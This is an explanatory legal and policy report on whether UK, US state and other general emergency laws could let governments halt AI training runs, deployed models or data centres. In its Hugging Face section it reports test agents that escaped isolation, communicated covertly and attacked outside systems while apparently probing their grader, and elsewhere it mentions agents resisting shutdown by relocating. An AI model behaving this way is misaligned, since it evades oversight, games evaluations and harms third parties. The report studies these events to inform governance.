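# Could governments use general emergency laws to stop AI?

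## What are general emergency laws, and why consider them for AI?

A general emergency law is a statute or constitutional provision that gives the executive extra powers in many kinds of emergency, such as floods, epidemics, armed attacks and power grid failures. Examples include Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and Canada's Emergencies Act. Neither mentions artificial intelligence, but both are worded broadly because legislatures cannot foresee every kind of disaster. A government facing a dangerous AI system might therefore use such a law if no AI-specific law let it act. Whether courts would uphold its order, and whether the order would last long enough to be useful, depends on details that vary considerably between countries.

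Governments usually stop dangerous things under sectoral law, which gives powers over one field, such as aviation, energy or public health. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, used its own emergency order to ground two Boeing 737 models in March 2019. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, places such orders in a tradition that goes back at least to 1893, when Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes. The UK's network and information systems regulations (NIS regulations) are sectoral law for cyber security. They bind operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers. In a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister called their scope "precise". The drawback of such precision is that an unforeseen hazard may not belong to any sector.

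Ordinary policing powers are limited in a different way, because police generally need grounds to suspect an offence before they can arrest someone, search a building or seize a computer, and their powers apply to particular people and objects. Unlike breaking into a hospital's network, training a very capable AI model generally isn't a crime, however alarming the model may be. The US executive order on AI of June 2026 shows the same limit. According to Perez, its only firm power to interrupt AI activity is an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and this applies only after someone has committed the offence.

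Emergency law can bind people who have done nothing wrong. A government can use it to close a shop, evacuate a valley or commandeer a lorry when the situation requires it. That makes it attractive for controlling AI, whose dangers may come from lawful activity, but it is also why legislatures usually attach conditions to these powers.

### The four parts of an emergency law

The first thing to look for in any such law is the trigger, meaning the facts that must exist, or that the government must believe exist, before it can use the power. Some triggers require harm that has already happened, while others accept harm that is likely or imminent. Triggers also differ in whether they leave the judgment largely to ministers or require facts that a court can check. Many include a last-resort test, which allows the government to use emergency powers only if existing law is inadequate.

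To stop an AI company, officials also need a law that lets them give binding orders to private firms and enforce those orders through penalties or other means. A law with a broad trigger is of little use for this if it only lets officials move soldiers, spend money or direct other public bodies.

The time limit is usually a sunset clause, which ends an emergency or an emergency measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it. How often it can be renewed, and who decides, can matter more than the length of the first period.

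Finally, legislatures and courts can check the use of emergency powers. A legislature may have to approve an emergency, or may have the power to end one. Through judicial review, courts examine whether the government acted within its legal powers. In many countries this includes a proportionality test, which requires that the measure suit its aim and restrict rights no more than that aim justifies.

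India's Disaster Management Act 2005 is one example of a general emergency law. It defines a disaster as a grave occurrence, natural or man-made, that causes substantial suffering or damage and is beyond the affected community's ability to cope. The central government used the Act to impose the nationwide lockdown of March 2020. The Act sets no general expiry date for directions issued under it.

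Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 lets the Governor-General, on the Prime Minister's advice, declare an emergency for up to three months at a time, even when the harm is likely but has not yet happened. The declaration adds few direct powers over private business. Its main effects are to make emergency powers in other federal statutes available and to let ministers relax administrative requirements.

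New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002 lists "technological failure" among the events that can amount to an emergency. During a state of emergency, officials may direct any person to stop an activity that may cause or substantially contribute to an emergency. A state of emergency lapses after seven days unless officials extend it.

On wording alone, the New Zealand text comes closest to a power to stop an AI system, but it also has the shortest time limit, one week. That is enough time to deal with a gas leak but probably not to settle a dispute over whether a company's next model is safe. The Australian Act covers harm that has not happened yet, but a government using it would still have to find the power to act in another statute. A law can therefore meet one of the four criteria and fail another, and a halt requires all four.

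### What a halt order could require

In this report, a halt order is a binding government order to stop training an AI model, withdraw a deployed one, or switch off the computers that run it. A law that could support one of these actions may not support the others.

The simplest order to picture is one to stop a training run, which is the computation that produces or improves a model and often lasts weeks or months. It runs on a large cluster of chips controlled by one company, sometimes in another company's data centre. Developers routinely save copies of the unfinished model during the run, so a pause need not destroy their work. But the saved copies remain usable, and an order that covered only the computation would not settle whether the company could run, copy or export them.

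A company that runs a deployed model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly by cutting off users' access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US directive based on export-control law. Withdrawal is harder if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may then have a copy and an order to the developer doesn't remove copies held by others.

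Switching off a data centre is blunter because it stops everything in the building, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. Perez compares this with process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and with railways, where halting one train affects the whole network. Shutting down a data centre that hosts a hospital's records could likewise cause harm and disrupt services elsewhere. Gentler options include revoking an AI agent's credentials or its access to tools. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by itself, such as running code or using other services, with little human involvement. Perez also stresses that a capable agent, unlike a plant or a train, may carry on at another site after the first is shut down, or may act to defeat the attempt to stop it.

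An order could also pause a whole sector, for example by forbidding any training run above a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. Miotti described that as about the size of ChatGPT. Today's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is well above that cap, so it would now restrict far more than a few experimental projects.

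Miotti also proposed regular drills, in which regulators would measure how long it took them to halt a training run or withdraw access to a model. An emergency power that expires in seven days is less useful if officials spend three of those days working out whom to contact.

A more basic objection to all these orders is that they apply only within the country's borders. The UK's Cabinet Office made this objection in 2026, when it told the BBC that the country cannot "simply turn AI off". As Mondaq (2026) summarises the argument, blocking access at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. This is a strong reason to doubt that one medium-sized country could halt frontier AI by itself, but a weaker reason to have no halt power at all, since some dangerous systems will be running on computers inside the country.

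### The Hugging Face attack and the missing power

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test's roughly 1,200 AI agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, whose findings Perez cites, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the automated scorer that was grading them.

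Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No government ordered anything, and one would have struggled to order the responsible company to act during those four days, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which company it was. Mondaq also reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left a test environment connected to the internet. The companies' accounts differ on whether the models set out to escape, but in both cases the models did real damage during what their developers thought was a contained test.

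Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists the incident among the grounds for proposals in the House of Lords to give statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. At the time, neither Britain nor the United States had a general statutory power to order an AI system stopped.

Perez reported in October 2026 that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure. The June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven.

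British AI policy was changing in late 2026, but not towards a power to halt AI. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. The government then rejected a Lords proposal for last-resort shutdown powers, and on 19 October it tabled its own AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats.

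Commentators disagree about how far that amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, with sanctions for firms that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, criticizes the clause as too weak and describes a power to gather information after an incident arising from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Neither describes a power to switch anything off. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" at the start of December.

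Perez has some evidence on how much the lack of legal authority matters in practice. Two language models independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and 1,213 remained after screening. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The coding involves a good deal of guesswork about what might have been done, and few reported incidents come anywhere near a national emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much of any statute, because a minister could have full legal authority to stop the agents that worry governments most and no working means of using it.

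### Three test cases

Emergency laws are easiest to compare when they are applied to the same facts. So most of the comparison here uses three hypothetical cases, each harder to fit into the usual idea of an emergency than the one before.

In Case A, AI agents running in a domestic data centre are breaking into hospital and payment networks. The harm is happening now, and national authorities can reach the computers. Most people would call this an emergency, but police and cyber-security law may already be adequate, in which case emergency powers would fail a last-resort test. Switching off the data centre may also hurt bystanders, and officials have to know which data centre it is. When an attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled it, but the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible,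 according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

In Case B, government evaluators judge that a training run carries a serious risk of loss of control within months. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. No harm has occurred, so the government has only a forecast to act on. The AI Security Institute has already given ministers a more general warning. Burnham told MPs that the Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. One of the guardrails he then proposed, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Case B is about whether anyone has the legal power to step in before any harm occurs. It also raises what Perez calls epistemic standing, the question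 of whose knowledge counts, because the developer's own experts may know the model better than the government's do.

In Case C, the government wants to stop all training above a compute threshold for two years. No single system is the cause, and most of the companies affected may have done nothing more dangerous than their competitors. The idea has some support inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though this is a weaker request than a two-year national ban. A government could defend the pause as a way to buy time for safety research or a treaty. The obvious objection is that two years is long enough for a parliament to pass an ordinary law, so the government would have little excuse for using an emergency order.

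## Could UK ministers stop AI under the Civil Contingencies Act?

Ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act to stop an AI attack that was already under way, but only for 30 days at a time. Part 2 of the UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets them make emergency regulations, which are temporary law that takes effect before Parliament votes on it. These regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do. The main reason for saying "probably" is that no government has ever used Part 2, so no court has had to decide whether a minister used it lawfully. (Part 1 deals with planning by councils, emergency services and utility companies, and has little bearing on a halt order.)

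### Is an AI attack an emergency?

Section 19 covers three kinds of emergency: an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, one that threatens serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Because the third kind is limited to war and terrorism, it may not cover the attack on hospitals and payments in Case A, even though most people would call that a security matter. The Act uses the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, under which an attack on an electronic system counts only if the attacker means to influence a government or intimidate the public, and is acting for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

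An AI agent with no human sponsor would be hard to fit into this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no apparent political cause.

The human-welfare limb fits much better because it applies regardless of who or what causes the harm. It covers events that involve, cause or may cause loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, property damage, or disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Case A disrupts communications, health services and the supply of money, and it probably also involves injury and death if operating theatres lose their computers. An event qualifies if it "may cause" one of these harms, so ministers don't have to wait for a patient to die. They also don't need to know who is behind the attack, which matters in practice, as the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed.

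The list in this limb is closed, so an AI agent that quietly copied every tax record in the country without disrupting anything might not create an emergency. The harm probably also has to be widespread. Under Part 1, which covers planning, an emergency can threaten damage in "a place" in the United Kingdom. For emergency powers, the Act instead refers to the United Kingdom, one of its four Parts (England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) or a region. This difference suggests that frozen screens at one hospital would not be enough, but that failing hospitals and card payments across the South East of England would be.

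The Secretary of State can add the disruption of another supply, system, facility or service to the list, which could in principle include cloud computing. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first, so this is better done before an emergency.

An emergency under section 19 may also be outside the country, for example if the agents were attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Virginia. Ministers could then make regulations, but they would have very little to regulate except the connections coming into Britain.

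### The "triple lock" and the last-resort test

The government calls the conditions for using Part 2 the "triple lock". According to the Cabinet Office's consultation paper *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the measures must be necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or mitigating some aspect or effect of it; and they must be appropriate and proportionate.

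Case A meets the timing requirement because the attack is happening. It is much harder to say whether trouble forecast within months, as in Case B, could ever count as "about to occur". Urgency is also easy to show in Case A, since hospitals are losing their systems by the hour. The remaining requirement is necessity, to which the last-resort test applies.

The Cabinet Office describes emergency regulations as "a last resort option" and tells planners at every level not to assume that they will be available. The Act is more generous to ministers, because most doubt about whether a measure is needed counts in their favour. Under section 21, a measure is necessary if making it under existing law would risk serious delay, if checking whether existing law would suffice would risk serious delay, or if existing law "might be insufficiently effective". Serious delay means a delay that "might" cause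 serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to deal with it.

On the first morning of Case A, police could apply for a warrant to seize computers if they suspected an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. But they would need to find the right machines among thousands. It is also unclear who has committed an offence if nobody told the agents to attack. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a network or service on grounds of public safety or national security. That might cut the data centre off from the internet, if the government's lawyers were satisfied that the section covered the right company and that nothing else depended on the same connection. The NIS regulations would probably help less, because they are meant to make operators protect their own systems.

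Any of these might work, but section 21 does not require the government to prove that they would fail. If finding out would take until evening, and the delay might kill people, the uncertainty is enough to make emergency regulations necessary. The government's case is weaker if the attack drags on. By the fourth day, its lawyers would have had time to check section 132, and a court might ask why ministers had not used it.

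New legislation could also make the last-resort test harder to pass. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a transcript of the Commons debate of 16 June, Part 4 of the Bill lets ministers give directions in the interests of national security, and the Bill also brings data centres under the NIS regulations. If a direction under the new law could stop the agents, ministers would have less need of the Civil Contingencies Act. If it was unclear whether a direction could stop them, ministers would face the same uncertainty as before.

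### What the regulations could order

Under section 22, emergency regulations may include any provision that Parliament could make by statute, as long as the person making them is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The section gives examples, several of which suit a halt order well. Regulations may prohibit "specified activities", which could include running a particular model or continuing a particular training run. They may give an official the power to issue directions, including orally. They may provide for property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. They may also set aside other Acts of Parliament, which would matter if a data centre operator objected that another law obliged it to keep its services running.

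Whether a file of model weights is "property" that someone can destroy is debatable, but it would not matter much here. The examples in section 22 do not limit the general power, and Parliament could certainly pass an Act requiring a company to delete a file.

On 2 June 2026, while promoting an amendment that would create a dedicated shutdown power, the Labour MP Alex Sobel told MPs that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangers people, the economy or infrastructure (*Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament). He is right that no minister has a standing power to do this, but his claim goes too far as a description of what the law would allow in an emergency. In Case A, a Secretary of State could create the power and use it the same day.

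Sobel's point is stronger if the button means a physical switch. A regulation does not install one, nor does it identify which cable to pull or which customers' work is on which rack. Emergency regulations can be made only once an emergency exists or is about to, so they cannot make a data centre prepare for a shutdown months earlier.

Under section 23, emergency regulations may not conscript anyone into military service, prohibit strikes, alter criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. None of these prohibitions protects AI companies in particular. The limit that matters most for a halt is on punishment. The regulations can make disobeying them an offence, but only one tried in the lowest criminal courts, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison or a fine at level 5, the top of the standard scale. Level 5 fines have been unlimited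 in England and Wales since 2015, but are capped at £5,000 in Scotland.

The threat of three months in prison might well persuade the manager of a British data centre to comply, but it is less likely to worry an executive in California. If a company refused, the government's main leverage would be sending officials into the data centre to disconnect the machines, which the regulations could authorise. That works for Case A, where the computers are in Britain.

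### A regulation for one data centre

Suppose the attack begins early on Monday 1 March 2027, and investigators trace the agents to a data centre in Slough, west of London. The King usually makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a legal instrument he approves on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, a "senior Minister of the Crown" (the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners) can make the regulations alone. The Security Minister might know most about the attack but, as a minister of state, could not make them.

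The regulations must open with a statement by the minister that specifies the nature of the emergency. In it, the minister must also declare that the triple lock is satisfied, that the regulations are compatible with human rights and, if acting alone, that there was no time for an Order in Council. For Slough, the statement might describe an AI-driven attack that is disrupting health services and payments. The Act does not require the minister to name a culprit.

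The drafter would then have to decide how much to stop. The effect of the regulations must be "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency they deal with, and the building may also hold records for hospitals that the agents have not touched. A sensible draft would therefore begin with the narrowest order that would work. It might forbid anyone to run the agents or the model behind them, and require the operator to suspend the accounts they use and block their outgoing traffic. A named official could order the operator to cut power only if that failed, first to part of the building and then to all of it. The draft would also need to require the operator to preserve logs and saved copies of the model as evidence for investigators, and forbid it to send copies elsewhere, because an exported copy could restart the attack.

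The regulations must also specify the regions where they have effect and require a senior minister to appoint a coordinator for each one. The regions are those in the Regional Development Agencies Act 1998, although the agencies closed in 2012. Even regulations about a single data centre in Slough would therefore need a Regional Nominated Coordinator for the South East.

The choice of region matters because AI agents could move between sites. If the regulations covered only the South East and the agents copied themselves to a data centre in Cardiff, ministers would have to make new regulations. If the regulations covered the whole country, the government would need coordinators for Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and nine English regions, and it would have to consult the devolved administrations. However, a senior minister can dispense with consultation when the matter is urgent, and failing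 to consult does not make the regulations invalid. Regulations may also let an official specify particular places and activities later. Nationwide regulations could therefore come into force before anyone knew which data centre was involved, and an official could name the building once investigators had found it. This makes the nationwide approach look clearly better for stopping mobile agents, though a court would scrutinise its proportionality more closely.

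If the minister made the regulations on 1 March and laid them before Parliament the next day, the first month would run roughly as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | A Secretary of State makes the regulations. The operator receives its first direction. Day 1 of 30. |
| Tuesday 2 March | The government lays the regulations before Parliament, which it must do as soon as reasonably practicable. Day 1 of 7 for approval. |
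| Friday 5 March | Last day for each House to meet, if it was in recess when the minister made the regulations and was not due back by this date. |
| Monday 8 March | Last day for both the Commons and the Lords to approve. If either fails to, the regulations lapse at midnight. |
| 9 to 30 March | The regulations continue. The two Houses can end or amend them if both pass a resolution to do so. |
| Tuesday 30 March | Day 30. The regulations lapse at midnight unless they set an earlier date. |

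The thirtieth day falls just after the Easter weekend, when MPs are usually away. Ministers could continue the halt by making new regulations, ideally the week before so that they wouldn't have to recall both Houses. The Act provides for Parliament to be recalled from a recess or between sessions, but not during a general election campaign, when Parliament has dissolved and there are no MPs to recall.

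Thirty days is a reasonable amount of time for Case A. The operator could remove the agents, hospitals could restore their systems, and investigators could find out how the attack started. But thirty days is too short for the two-year pause in Case C, unless ministers can keep making new regulations, which raises separate legal problems.

The expiry date also matters less for orders with permanent effects, because under sections 26 and 27 a lapse does not affect anything already done under the regulations. A ban on running the model ends on 30 March, and the company can switch the model back on the next day if no other law prevents it. But if officials have ordered the company to delete every copy of the weights, the model is gone, and the company may have lost something that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to make. The company would certainly go to court over such an order.

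### What a court could do

The company's best argument would come from human rights law. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches rights protected by the Human Rights Act, but they cannot strike the Act down. They can, however, quash emergency regulations that breach those rights, because section 30 of the Civil Contingencies Act treats the regulations as subordinate legislation, even where they amend an Act. The Civil Contingencies Act also requires ministers to consider the importance of keeping the High Court and Parliament able to deal with challenges to the regulations.

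The most relevant right for a data centre operator or an AI developer is the protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state may control or take property in the public interest, but it has to strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights, and taking property without any compensation is usually hard to justify. Section 22 permits confiscation and destruction without compensation, but a minister who relied on that would risk losing in court. Regulations for Slough ought to include a compensation scheme, at least for customers who had nothing to do with the agents.

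The company would be less likely to succeed in arguing that there was no emergency. The Act requires only that the minister be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. Courts normally read such wording as requiring an honest belief on reasonable grounds, and they are reluctant to question a government's assessment of danger while the danger is still present. With hospitals visibly in trouble, the government could meet this test fairly easily, but it would find it much harder if its only evidence were a disputed technical evaluation.

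A judge could also consider the last-resort test, where the government's own record might count against it. Ministers have had years of warnings about AI, and in 2026 they turned down a proposal for a dedicated power. A company could argue that they were using emergency regulations to make up for legislation they had chosen not to pass. In Case A this argument would probably fail, because section 21 is about whether the need is urgent now and has no exception for governments that should have prepared better. However, the government itself took a much stricter view of the test in 2020.

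### Why no government has used Part 2

Governments used the law that Part 2 replaced, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, more often. It let the monarch proclaim an emergency for up to a month at a time, and the government could then make regulations, which both Houses had to approve within seven days. Governments declared 12 emergencies under the Act between 1921 and 1973, and each involved an industrial dispute. Edward Heath's government declared five of them in less than four years.

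The 1920 Act applied when interference with food, water, fuel, light or transport was on a scale that would deprive people of the essentials of life. An attack on payment systems and hospital computers would not clearly have qualified. The 2004 Act covers a much wider range of emergencies, yet governments have never used its emergency powers, after using those in the 1920 Act a dozen times in about fifty years. This is partly because large strikes in essential industries became rarer after the 1980s. But the country has since had terrorist bombings, serious floods and a pandemic, so a lack of emergencies cannot fully explain the change.

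The Cabinet Office prefers sectoral law, such as the powers that cover disruption to energy or water supplies, for two reasons. Parliament has already examined those powers to make sure they suit the circumstances they were written for, and they work better in practice because the people who apply or obey them already know what they contain. These are good reasons where a sectoral law exists, but they have little force for AI, because no sectoral law gives ministers the power to halt it and neither officials nor companies have established rules to follow.

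The pandemic shows how strongly the government prefers other legislation to the Civil Contingencies Act. When it ordered people in England to stay at home in March 2020, it used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. It also put a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, through Parliament in less than a week. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that according to legal advice the Civil Contingencies Act was meant for things the government could not have known about in advance, and by then ministers had known about the virus for weeks. The government also regarded Part 2 of the Act as unavailable as long as other legislation was sufficient.

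The academics Andrew Blick and Clive Walker criticised the government for not using the Civil Contingencies Act during the Covid pandemic. They argued that the Act was designed for such a crisis and would have given Parliament more control. The dates support their claim about Parliament. Ministers made the lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, using an urgent procedure in the 1984 public health Act, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, both Houses would have had to approve the regulations within a week of receiving them, and ministers would have had to make new ones before the end of April to continue the lockdown.

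The text of Part 2 also gives little support to the claim that it is only for surprises. Section 21 contains no such condition, and it covers emergencies that are "about to occur", which somebody must have foreseen. The government had a better argument on the last-resort test, because the 1984 Act, a public health statute, already gave ministers broad powers over infectious disease. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed, in a case brought by the businessman Simon Dolan, that those powers were wide enough to support a lockdown. It is therefore difficult to say that ministers needed Part 2 for very long, if at all.

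The last-resort test would be easier to satisfy for AI than it was in 2020, because there is no AI equivalent of the 1984 Act. But AI would be a poor candidate if Part 2 were really reserved for things the government could not have known about. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis telling an MP in February 2026 that the government's National Risk Register already lists the challenges of AI as a "chronic risk". A government lawyer who accepted the 2020 advice might tell ministers that they had foreseen the problem and should legislate. The sensible reply is that foreseeing a type of danger differs from foreseeing that it will reach hospitals in the South East on a particular Monday. Still, this disagreement could take up the first day of a crisis, and the government could settle it beforehand by saying publicly that it no longer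 holds the 2020 view.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's 2025 report on political decision-making offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. It recommended that the government review Part 2 and consider using it as an interim framework. Emergency regulations would cover the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament could pass more specific legislation with appropriate safeguards. The Inquiry had pandemics in mind, but the arrangement would suit an AI attack at least as well. Ministers would have their powers within hours, and Parliament would have up to 30 days to pass a proper statute. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week, so 30 days ought to be long enough for a short law about a known attack, though it might not be long enough for a good law about AI in general.

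### The 2026 review, and what ministers have said about AI

The Cabinet Office opened a review of the Act on 14 July 2026 and took submissions until 4 October. The law requires it to review only the detailed planning regulations, every five years, but it chose to review the whole Act, as it had before. On Part 2, it asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate and whether the arrangements for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were appropriate, and it invited further comments of up to 250 words. It did not mention AI in any of these questions. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 27 December 2026, or explain why it could not. Changing the Act itself would require a new Act of Parliament.

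Two days after the review opened, the Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the Civil Contingencies Act was one of the arrangements that came out of the peace dividend at the end of the Cold War (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said the country now had to adjust to hybrid warfare, cyber attacks and foreign interference. In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason writes that the Act's Part 2 powers are "widely regarded as inadequate in case of war", and that in 2004 Britain stopped maintaining its War Book, the detailed instructions for moving departments onto a war footing. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Lords committee that the government was in effect rebuilding the war books.

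This kind of preparation could save most of a day in issuing a halt order. A minister who already had a draft regulation and a list of who runs each data centre could act within an hour or two. Some of the groundwork exists. The Record reported that when the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, it promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor threats to them. But the designation is meant to keep data centres running, and the sector is also exempt from energy blackouts, so officials who have spent years protecting the centres' power supply would have to learn how to shut one down safely.

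No minister appears to have said publicly whether Part 2 covers an AI emergency. The closest statement is from October 2025, when an MP asked Jarvis how adequate the Act was for responding to cyber attacks. He called the legislation "deliberately broad ranging" and said that the government had arrangements for a range of emergencies, including cyber attacks (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). This is some evidence that ministers think a cyber attack can be an emergency under the Act, though that is already fairly clear from section 19. He didn't mention AI or emergency regulations, so his answer doesn't show whether ministers would use Part 2 to shut down the computers responsible for an attack.

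Other answers have been less relevant. In November 2025 a peer asked what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing rules already applied to AI, giving data protection, competition, equality and sectoral regulation as examples, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of those would stop the agents in Slough. It is also unclear how much legal work the government has done in private. When an MP asked in July 2026 how often departments had consulted the government's senior lawyers about using emergency powers in civil emergency planning, the Solicitor General declined to answer, citing the convention that governments do not disclose whether they have taken such advice (UK Parliament, 2026).

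The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has argued that existing law is not good enough. The Centre's proposal, reported by TIME in September 2025, would let ministers make technology companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency. One of the Centre's staff told TIME that relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" would not necessarily be the best approach.

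In principle, emergency regulations could do both things the Centre wants, at least to companies within reach of British law. But ministers can use Part 2 to compel a company to hand over information only when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. In Case A, the failing hospitals are clear evidence of an emergency. If a dangerous model has not yet harmed anyone, however, the developer may hold most of the evidence that an emergency is coming, and ministers would need that evidence before they could use the power to demand it.

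## Could a US governor close an AI company as governors closed businesses in 2020?

No court has ruled on emergency regulations under Part 2 of Britain's Act, but American courts heard many challenges to state emergency orders during the pandemic. In March 2020 governors closed restaurants, gyms, golf courses and many shops, often within days of declaring an emergency, and some of the owners sued. The governors won most of the leading cases. A governor trying to stop the attack in Case A could cite those rulings as precedents and, in California, rely on a very broad statute.

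However, the 2020 orders are a weaker precedent for AI than they seem. Governors issued them to keep people apart, so they closed buildings and mostly left computers running. A governor would also face two problems that a British minister does not. Federal law can override a state's order, and a company's computers may be in another state.

### The police power

Governors closed businesses under the states' "police power", the general power to govern, which includes making laws for public health and safety. The states have this power but the federal government does not, according to *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* (2024), a California Court of Appeal ruling on pandemic limits that had closed an indoor mini-golf course. Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the US Constitution.

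The police power belongs mainly to a state's legislature. Because legislatures may be too slow in an emergency, they have passed statutes that let the governor use some of this power after declaring that the statute's conditions are met. Some statutes only let a governor spend money, move state employees or relax licensing rules, while others let a governor give orders to private businesses. After the same cyber attack, one governor might therefore be able to shut down a data centre, while another could do little more than send help to hospitals.

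### California's statute

California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading developers have their headquarters there. Its general emergency law is the *California Emergency Services Act* (1970). SCOCAblog's *It's Time to Amend the Emergency Services Act* traces the Act's central power to the Second World War, when legislators feared a Japanese attack and wanted the governor to have an alternative to martial law.

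California's *Government Code section 8558* defines a state of emergency as conditions of disaster, or of extreme peril to people and property, within the state. It lists examples of causes, such as fire, flood, epidemic and drought, and excludes labour disputes. *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added "cyberterrorism" to the list. A company might object that an AI agent with no political aim cannot commit terrorism, but this would do little to help it, because the list ends with "or other conditions". The British list of harms, by contrast, is closed.

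The emergency must also be too big for a single city or county, and must "require the combined forces of a mutual aid region or regions". This wording suits wildfires, where neighbouring counties lend each other fire engines. It fits malicious software less well, because that kind of help wouldn't stop the software. But if hospitals across the Bay Area lost their computer systems, they would need to send patients elsewhere and share staff, which would probably meet this requirement.

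Section 8625 of the California Legislature's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) also requires the governor to have a request from a local official or find that local authority is inadequate. This test is much easier to satisfy than the British last-resort test because it concerns what cities and counties can do, so the governor doesn't have to show that existing state law would fail.

California's *Government Code section 8627* lets a governor who has proclaimed an emergency exercise "all police power vested in the state" within the designated area. The governor's written orders take effect immediately and have the force of law. The governor may also suspend regulatory statutes that hinder the response, and commandeer "any private property or personnel" if the state pays their reasonable value. Newspapers and broadcasters are exempt from commandeering, but data centres are not. The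 power to commandeer personnel could be useful, because the people who know how to isolate a few racks without shutting down the whole building probably work for the operator.

California's *Government Code section 8665* makes disobeying a governor's emergency order a misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The fine would be trivial for a frontier AI company, so a governor would have to rely on the threat of jail, a court injunction or enforcement by state officers.

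The Act has no sunset clause. California's *Government Code section 8629* requires the governor to end an emergency "at the earliest possible date that conditions warrant". The legislature can also end it at any time by passing a concurrent resolution in both houses, which the governor cannot veto. The Covid emergency lasted from March 2020 until early 2023. An AI emergency could in principle last just as long, which makes California's law far more suitable than Britain's for a long halt, but also easier to abuse.

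### What the courts decided about the 2020 closures

Business owners who sued over the 2020 closures generally argued that the emergency statute did not cover the order and that a legislature could not lawfully give a governor so much power.

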